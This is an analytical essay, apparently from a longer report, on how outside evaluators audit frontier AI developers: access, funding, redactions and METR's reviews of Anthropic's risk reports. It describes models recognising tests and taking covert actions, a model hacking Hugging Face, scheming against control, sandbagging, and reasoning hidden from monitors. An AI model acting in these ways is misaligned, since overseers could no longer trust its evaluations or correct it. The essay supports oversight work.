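Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume models can recognise tests and that this affects every black-box result. Its best evidence comes from an experiment it ran with OpenAI on an earlier model, o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, when they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers cannot edit a model's reasoning this way, so they cannot measure how much its behaviour depends on thinking it is in a test.

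Apollo wants evaluators to receive, at minimum, the model's full reasoning text, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to retrain it. It also proposes that if the developer's own staff used some kind of access for a safety test, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This rule is practical because the developer has already built the tools, but it is less helpful for dangers the developer has never investigated. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator, so it has an interest in wider access.

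Evaluators also need access early in development. They have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices with access like that of its own staff. They can question engineers, examine monitoring software in its real setting and ask for more records when something looks wrong. METR spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic in March 2026 and found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. A copy of the monitoring system set up for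 remote testing might not have shown them, and an outsider would have struggled to confirm that the copy was accurate.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI has since started pilots with four groups, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. But the access appears to be much more restricted than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

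*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of access for Transluce, a non-profit research group. From early December 2026, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal. They can read full reasoning text, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some tests of their own, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It is still far more than a customer has, and it is enough to judge whether the tests OpenAI selected are good, though not to establish that OpenAI selected the right ones.

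### Security objections

Deeper access gives outsiders more to steal, leak or misuse. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They wrote their study for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google, after workshops and consultations involving 39 experts.

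Even limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind a model's words, may let an evaluator work out details of the model's size and design. An evaluator who can switch off the safeguards could ask the model for help with a cyberattack. One who works for several developers might carry one company's methods to another without meaning to.

Because of these risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend controlling access according to how dangerous it is and dividing the duties between the developer and the evaluator. They say evaluators should get only the access their task requires, for a limited time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the developer doesn't have to send login details over the internet and can require evaluators to use company computers. They cite European Central Bank inspectors, who work in a lockable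 room at the bank and can read its systems but not change them. They also mention American rules that bar some senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised.

On-site work also creates risks, since evaluators may overhear conversations or see unrelated projects. But companies already manage these risks with new employees, who may be freer than evaluators to move to a competitor.

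### What developers want evaluators to do

Developers complain that many outside evaluations use a poor test set-up. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which kind of claim they are testing and choose a set-up that suits it. To find out what a model can do, they should give it good tools and a generous budget. To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could carry out.

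These choices can change a result substantially. When AISI raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and METR excluded successes achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

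The advice is sound for tests of ability, although it gives OpenAI some influence over how others test its models, because it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. More importantly, the playbook doesn't try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, according to a footnote. A developer can therefore follow all of OpenAI's advice and still have no agreed method for testing claims about misalignment, which matter most.

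The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a broader view of the evaluator's job. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, outsiders can confirm that a developer's tests are sound, test its claims with their own methods, and add skills or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum sees this work as a supplement to internal tests, not a replacement. These jobs need different access. An evaluator brought in for expertise in biology may need only the model, but one checking that the developer's tests are sound must see the questions, the grading and the failed runs.

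Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a further objection in its title and addresses how to make the results of these arrangements useful. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the difference between access and evidence. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked inside OpenAI for six days, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Someone told only that independent experts spent six days on site might have assumed they saw much more.

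### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues deal with this problem by grading the whole audit instead of access alone. Their four AI Assurance Levels also consider how long auditors spend and what they do. The table gives the main requirements, and each level includes the access of the levels below it. The readiness estimates date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
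|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, reasoning text, the ability to switch off filters, and limited internal information | The auditors' own tests of dangerous abilities, and a review of documents | Already feasible |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the developer's tests, and checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
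| 3. High | Several years | All models in full, training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use, and review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, and short-notice inspections of buildings and staff | Several independent teams, inspection of computer chips, and rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

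At level 1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them. They might report that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, a result that covers one system for a short time.

Level 2 is the first level at which auditors must repeat some of the developer's own tests. They can then check whether the company ran the tests as it described and whether it published only the favourable results. They do not need to repeat every test. If a developer reports 40 tests and has misreported four, auditors who pick ten at random have a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. If the developer has misreported only one, the chance falls to 25%, so auditors should include the tests on which the safety argument most depends.

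The sample must also come from a complete list. In a level 2 audit, the auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a model the company never mentioned. If they repeated a test exactly, they would also miss a flaw in its design, so they should vary some tests, as the NRC did with the AP600.

Auditors at level 3 should catch most concealment, because they can track the company's computing use and look wherever they like. But a company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring. Only level 4 aims to rule out deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues model it partly on how countries verify compliance with arms control treaties, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. Auditors would destroy sample chips to look for hidden changes.

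Level 4 is about deception by the company, not by the model. An honest developer with perfect records could still have a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in alignment methods would still cause uncertainty at level 3, and better records alone would not remove that uncertainty at level 4.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

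OpenAI's pilots have features of more than one level. Transluce's access to internal tests and transcripts resembles level 2, but six weeks is a typical length for level 1. A company could accurately describe such a pilot by its deepest access, and an opponent could accurately describe it by its short duration.

### Technical checks that reveal little

Some technical checks let a developer prove how it ran a test without publishing the questions or the model. The easiest is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file before running the test. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file does. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a different file with the same string.

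A developer can put its questions, grading rules and pass mark in a file, publish the file's fingerprint, and then run the test. Later it shows the file to an evaluator, who computes the fingerprint again. If the two match, the developer did not change the questions or pass mark after publishing the fingerprint. The developer should also include a long random string in the file. Otherwise someone who knew everything except the pass mark could try each likely value until the fingerprint matched. An ordinary laptop can compute the fingerprint of a typical test in seconds.

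A developer could still publish fingerprints of five tests and reveal only the one its model passed. It should therefore number every fingerprint and account for each one, so that a reader who sees five fingerprints and one result knows the developer may have picked a favorable result. The register cannot show whether the developer ran a test privately first and published its fingerprint only because the model passed. An evaluator can guard against this by adding new questions after the developer has finalized the model.

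A secure enclave helps when neither the developer nor the evaluator wants to show its material to the other. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. The developer loads an encrypted model and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. Only the agreed results come out, so the evaluator never gets the model's weights and the developer never learns the questions, which it could otherwise train on. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it ran.

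Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use. The method also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and whoever had the chip before the test. Charnock and colleagues add, in their paper on access levels, that all the parties still have to be online at the same time.

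A third check is meant to prove which model produced an answer. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that a model with this fingerprint produces this answer to the question asked. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs would stop a developer from secretly testing a safer model than the one it sells.

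Producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, because the proof has to cover every step of the calculation. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. Spot checks could reduce the computing required. If a developer had substituted another model for 10% of its answers, an evaluator who demanded proofs for 50 randomly chosen answers would have a 99.5% chance of detecting the substitution. Auditors at level 2 would use a less certain method, comparing statistical patterns in the answers of the audited model and the public one.

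These checks can prove only that a developer ran a test as it said it did. A fingerprint of the instructions for Anthropic's misconfigured cyber tests would have matched even though the internet connection was live. A zero-knowledge proof would be just as valid if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. The checks can improve the likelihood ratio by stopping a developer from giving an unsafe system extra chances to pass, but they don't make that system less likely to pass the first time.

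### Checking a refusal rate and an alignment claim

Suppose a developer says its public chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons. An evaluator can check this with black-box access, as long as the developer allows the requests and does not suspend the account. The evaluator also needs the same version and safeguards that customers get, the developer's definition of a refusal, and enough of the developer's test questions to judge how hard they were.

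If the claim is true and the evaluator draws 1,000 suitable questions at random, the chatbot should fail to refuse about 10 of them. It would fail more than 17 times only about 1% of the time. If the true refusal rate were 97%, it would fail more than 17 times about 99% of the time. A few days of work could tell the two rates apart. The evaluator doesn't need the weights or the training records, and could repeat the test after each update.

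A small change in the claim can require more access. If the developer says the model itself refuses, without help from a filter, the evaluator needs a version with the filter switched off. If the developer says its safeguards can withstand an expert attacker, the evaluator needs time and money to build a serious attack, not just ask ordinary questions.

Suppose the developer says that its most capable internal model does not try to subvert the company's control over it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) divides this into four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. An outside evaluator needs different access to check each one.

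| What the developer must show | What the evaluator needs | What the evaluator could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, grading rules and transcripts | A reward that encouraged subversion in a way nobody recognised |
| Strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to subvert | The internal model, its reasoning text and activations, and a way to alter its awareness of being tested | A tendency that appears only outside tests |
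| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Complete logs, and proof that monitoring covered all use | An attempt that looked like ordinary work |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | The monitors, and permission to test them with planted examples | Reasoning that the model did not write down |

Reading a sample of transcripts cannot establish the "never" in the third claim. If staff have used the model 10 million times and an evaluator reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts without finding an attempt, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of attempts, which still allows up to 3,000 of them. To support "never", somebody has to search every transcript with a method that reliably recognises subversion, and nobody has shown that such a method exists.

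OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's evidence as a mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. An outsider who could repeat only the fixed tests would check only part of that evidence. A serious check of the alignment claim needs white-box access, training records and internal logs over many months, which is closer to level 3 than level 2.

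Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers all four claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months under agreed limits on access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

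When a developer won't provide the access needed to check its claim, an evaluator can still report on a narrower claim. For example, an evaluator with access to reasoning text and a few internal models could report that it found no attempts at subversion in a stated number of test runs, and state how often the models appeared to recognise the tests. A regulator could use these findings, as long as the developer did not present them as confirmation that the model is aligned.

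## Settling who pays the evaluator and who may publish

Even with full access, an outside evaluation adds little if the developer can pick a lenient evaluator or suppress an unfavourable report. In the earlier worked example, a pass that the developer selected from five attempts had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. A developer that hired five evaluators to run the same kind of test and let only one that reported a pass publish would mislead readers just as badly. Anyone relying on an outside evaluation should ask who chose the evaluator, who paid, who set the scope, who could end the work, and who could block or edit the report.

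Some of the best evidence that these terms matter comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off firms that filed false reports. Still, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings, since factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000.

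Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the Board's help. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new terms for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

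The researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories that were audited under the old terms, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of those factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some firms worked under both sets of terms at once and reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms signing up. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest factories cut the most. They had good reason to worry about an accurate report, because the Board had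 cut off the utilities of about one in ten factories the year before.

A clean reading was much stronger evidence of compliance under the new terms than under the old ones. Across all pollutants, about 44% of readings under the old terms were really over the limit. If auditors never failed a reading within the limit, they passed about 65% of those over it, so a clean reading had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Under the new terms, they passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, which raises the ratio to about 7. The auditors used the same measuring methods in both cases.

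### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators can face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors. If developers choose their own evaluators, an evaluator that hopes to be chosen again benefits from a reputation for leniency. The old rules on rotation and striking off did not solve this problem in Gujarat, so similar rules for AI evaluators might not be enough.

Adopting only one of the Gujarat reforms might not be enough either. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each, although they had some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee without re-checks would leave auditors free to take side payments, and re-checks would do less good if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

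Re-checks are harder to apply to alignment claims than to chimney readings. An engineering college could return to the same chimney, use the same method and learn whether the auditor's reading was roughly right. But two teams evaluating a model's alignment may agree because both missed the same problem, and paying them to agree would encourage them to share assumptions. Re-checks would work better for narrow claims, such as a refusal rate or whether a filter was switched on.

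Random assignment also needs a supply of competent evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the factories in the study. Far fewer organisations can examine an advanced AI model in depth, so a regulator might have to assign one from a short list. The regulator would also need the power to act on a bad report. Without the Board's penalties, Gujarat's factories would have had much less reason to clean up, however honest their auditors had become.

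### Ways of paying

In other industries, companies usually pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general made a deal with the rating agencies that required payment upfront, so an agency would not lose its fee by giving a poor rating, though it could still lose the next job.

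Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Meanwhile, they want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendlier contract. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. To oversee the auditors, they propose a non-profit body that would follow government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

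A company can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. NuScale paid for the NRC's review of its accident method, but it had no other American nuclear regulator to choose. Governments could similarly charge AI developers a levy and let a public body spend it on evaluations, much like Gujarat's central pool.

METR relies on donors instead. Its website lists foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. A technical assistance contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR has not taken money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs for its evaluations and also uses for research and engineering.

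Donations remove the most obvious reason to please a developer, but donors may not want to fund regular audits of every large developer at $1 million or more each. Some of METR's donors also give money specifically to reduce the dangers of AI, so a sceptic could suspect METR of leaning towards alarming conclusions.

### Who can block or edit the report

METR has gained more rights to publish since its first work with developers. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It says nobody should call this work an audit, and describes it as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight.

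METR's public report on its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 for OpenAI left out some material. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. They covered details of the checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. OpenAI also keeps some control over the scope of its newer pilots, including the one with Transluce.

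METR's report on internal AI agents in early 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published. METR may have had to accept this to get four competitors to take part, but a company could have approved the reassuring evidence and held back the rest.

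Anthropic could redact any part of the October 2026 review of its misalignment argument or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither, and that its feedback led to only minor changes and none to their conclusions. That is good evidence about this review, but a veto also limits how much readers can learn from a series of reviews, since they would see only those the company had allowed.

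Anthropic gave up that veto in a new arrangement it announced on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for six METR staff, who now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Сизов quotes the terms for publication in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), an article for a Ukrainian technology site. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

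Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

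For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work began in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Under the approach to risk assessment that METR set out in October, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information.

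| Term | Gujarat, old terms | Gujarat, new terms | METR at Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic |
| Who re-checks the work | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | No outside body has a duty to |
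| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The regulator | The public, after redactions |

A rating or a short summary can hide how uncertain a company is. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both versions could be accurate, but only readers of the private one would have known how close to two the company thought the speedup was.

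A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but did not explain in the letter why letting the committee read the material in private would be too risky. An American reactor vendor could not make the same choice with its regulator, the NRC, because the NRC's staff cannot base a safety finding on evidence the vendor refuses to submit.

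### Conflicts of interest and dependence on goodwill

Critics of the METR arrangement point to conflicts of interest in the auditing industry and call for stronger government regulation, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access well, but it is a poor guide to METR's independence because bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank cannot remove them, while no law requires Anthropic to host METR.

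Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test better than most auditors in other industries would. Its operational independence is less clear, because its team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers and with its models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a large consultancy that advises businesses on adopting AI. Readers of Accenture's evaluations would therefore need to know how much other business it does with Anthropic.

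Some critics have questioned METR's social ties as well. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which in 2022 received about $1.5 million in grants recommended by the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Few people study advanced AI safety, and they often know one another, so a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people able to do the work. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Readers must then decide for themselves how much to discount a judgement because of a disclosed conflict.

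Dependence on a developer's goodwill is harder to fix. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to see the models, and the developer could refuse access next time if the report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

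METR's right to comment on redactions is a partial answer, but it helps only as far as METR is willing to use it. To take invented figures, suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a redaction hides bad news for the company rather than a genuine secret. If METR would object in nine out of ten such cases, the absence of an objection lowers that chance to about 2%. If METR feared losing access and would object in only half of them, the chance would still be 11%. Readers can therefore learn more from an evaluator's comments, or lack of them, when the developer cannot remove the evaluator for commenting.

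Evaluators need skill as well as access and independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Her company has been in early talks to work with Anthropic as an evaluator.

### Confidential audits or published evidence

People who agree that outside evaluators should be independent still disagree about what those evaluators should publish. Brundage and colleagues want experts to examine a company's secrets and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. They argue that publishing evidence cannot create justified trust by itself, because many important details are rightly confidential and need expert interpretation. Under their proposal, the public would get a standardized report, possibly redacted,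 with the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full version.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to put verification first. She says companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. Researchers also lack a settled way to measure that risk. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

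Cotra gives several reasons for publishing the evidence. Developers could learn enough about each other's safety methods to try them, which is legally and socially difficult for competitors to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast progress than company staff do, could join the debate. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, since they can't easily tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one when they see only the verdict.

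She accepts that evaluators must leave some things out. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Readers must also trust that the evaluator isn't lying. But she thinks they should not have to trust the evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions, and says a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

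Brundage and colleagues share some ground with Cotra. Three of Brundage's coauthors worked at METR, although authorship of the paper does not imply agreement with every claim. The paper asks for audit methods to be transparent and reproducible where feasible, and Cotra thinks outside groups can play a valuable role in verification. They disagree mostly about how much secrecy is justified and how mature the science is. Brundage and colleagues assume that much important evidence must stay private and that experts already know enough to draw useful conclusions from it, at least at the lower levels of assurance, whereas Cotra assumes that companies could safely publish much more and that experts do not yet know enough for others to accept their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

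METR's assessment of Anthropic's research gives each side some support. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Cotra's argument is strongest in this situation, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently. But the evidence concerned ways to speed up AI research. Detail that would help competitors copy a safety method could, in this case, help them build dangerous models sooner. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so readers cannot easily tell how much the company would have redacted for safety alone.

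A confidential audit is easiest to justify when the question has a clear answer that an expert can check, such as whether a filter was running or whether a company reported all its test results. A verdict published without its evidence is worth much less when the question is a matter of judgement, such as whether a model is aligned. When the evidence really is too dangerous to publish, a second evaluator with the same access could examine it separately and publish its own conclusion, much as opposing experts can read a reactor vendor's secrets under a protective order. Agreement between the two evaluators would be more convincing if a regulator, rather than the developer, had chosen the second one.

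## What outside reviewers found inside AI companies

METR's website lists five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk, published between October 2025 and November 2026. METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion each time, but its opinion of the evidence varied widely, so its verdicts alone leave out most of what it found.

### The pilot report of 2025

The first review covered a practice version of the risk reports that Anthropic now issues regularly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions on their own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". They argued that Claude Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes and could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during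 complex work. They also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes broad access to documents and staff. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and samples from the company's alignment tests. It asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind METR's judgement, then followed up in writing and in calls. METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

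METR graded each main claim and found no problem serious enough to overturn the conclusion. Its main disagreement was that Anthropic's tests could have missed misaligned reasoning that the model might do "instinctually", without writing it down. METR thought such reasoning unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because staff would then give it less important work. METR rejected this argument, replying that such a model might want to mislead researchers about the trend or wait for a better opportunity.

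METR's review also made Anthropic's report more accurate. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then addressed many of METR's objections, and the final version of the review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Readers of the final documents therefore saw a better argument than the one Anthropic first gave METR, which made it harder for them to tell how careful the company is when nobody outside is checking.

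Customers could test Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, because both were in public use. But the public report omitted Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation it had used to train Opus 4 than to train an earlier model, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR said these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the report saying that it had shared this information with the reviewers.

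The two organisations used risk terms loosely. METR calls the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 "low" in its summary, but in the main text it agrees that the risk from Opus 4 is "very low". Less than a year later, news outlets reported Anthropic's change from one of these terms to the other.

### A report that changed during the review

Anthropic revised its next sabotage report, about Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. METR therefore reviewed both versions, one dated 11 February 2026 and one it received on 3 March, and published both reviews on 12 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version's content, and promised another review if any other changes affected its opinion.

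Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, finds the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in places. PulseAugur, a news site that uses a language model to write its summaries, reports that METR judged the risk low but worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment tests and that some misaligned behaviour could have gone undetected.

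Publishing both reviews lets readers see how the argument developed, much as the FAA keeps the first and last versions of a manufacturer's compliance listing. But readers may also pair a review with the wrong version of the report. Someone who downloaded Anthropic's public report on 12 March could have had the February text and a review of the March one, so readers should check that the dates match before treating a review as support for a particular document.

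### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued separately that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In a review published in May, METR wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its summary, Anthropic also mistakenly counted one person's unanswered question as a negative answer.

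One missing answer can matter in a small survey. In an invented example, none of 16 respondents says that a model could replace a researcher. If they are a random sample of staff, the 95% upper limit on the share of staff who would say so is 17%. If one of the 16 never answered, the limit rises only to 18%. But if that person had said yes, the limit would be 26%, and the company could no longer report a unanimous result. Somebody had to compare the summary with the original answers to find the miscount, because running the survey again would not have exposed it.

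METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had focused on full automation. AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all the work, and this speedup could also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Outsiders can check much of this evidence, and it is reasonably persuasive for a model with many customers, since some of them would probably announce such an achievement. It would be much weaker for an unreleased model like Model 2, because only the company's staff would know what the model had done.

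### Asking four companies the same questions

METR's report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also from May 2026, used a different process. METR called it a pilot and set a single assessment window for all four companies, from 16 February to 16 March. A fixed window makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering moment. It also makes clear which models the findings cover, though these don't include models that finished training a month later.

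METR stated that it had seen no further redacted information important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. This assurance is useful because METR had promised to mark the exceptions. But the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published, so readers could not compare the four companies on equal amounts of evidence.

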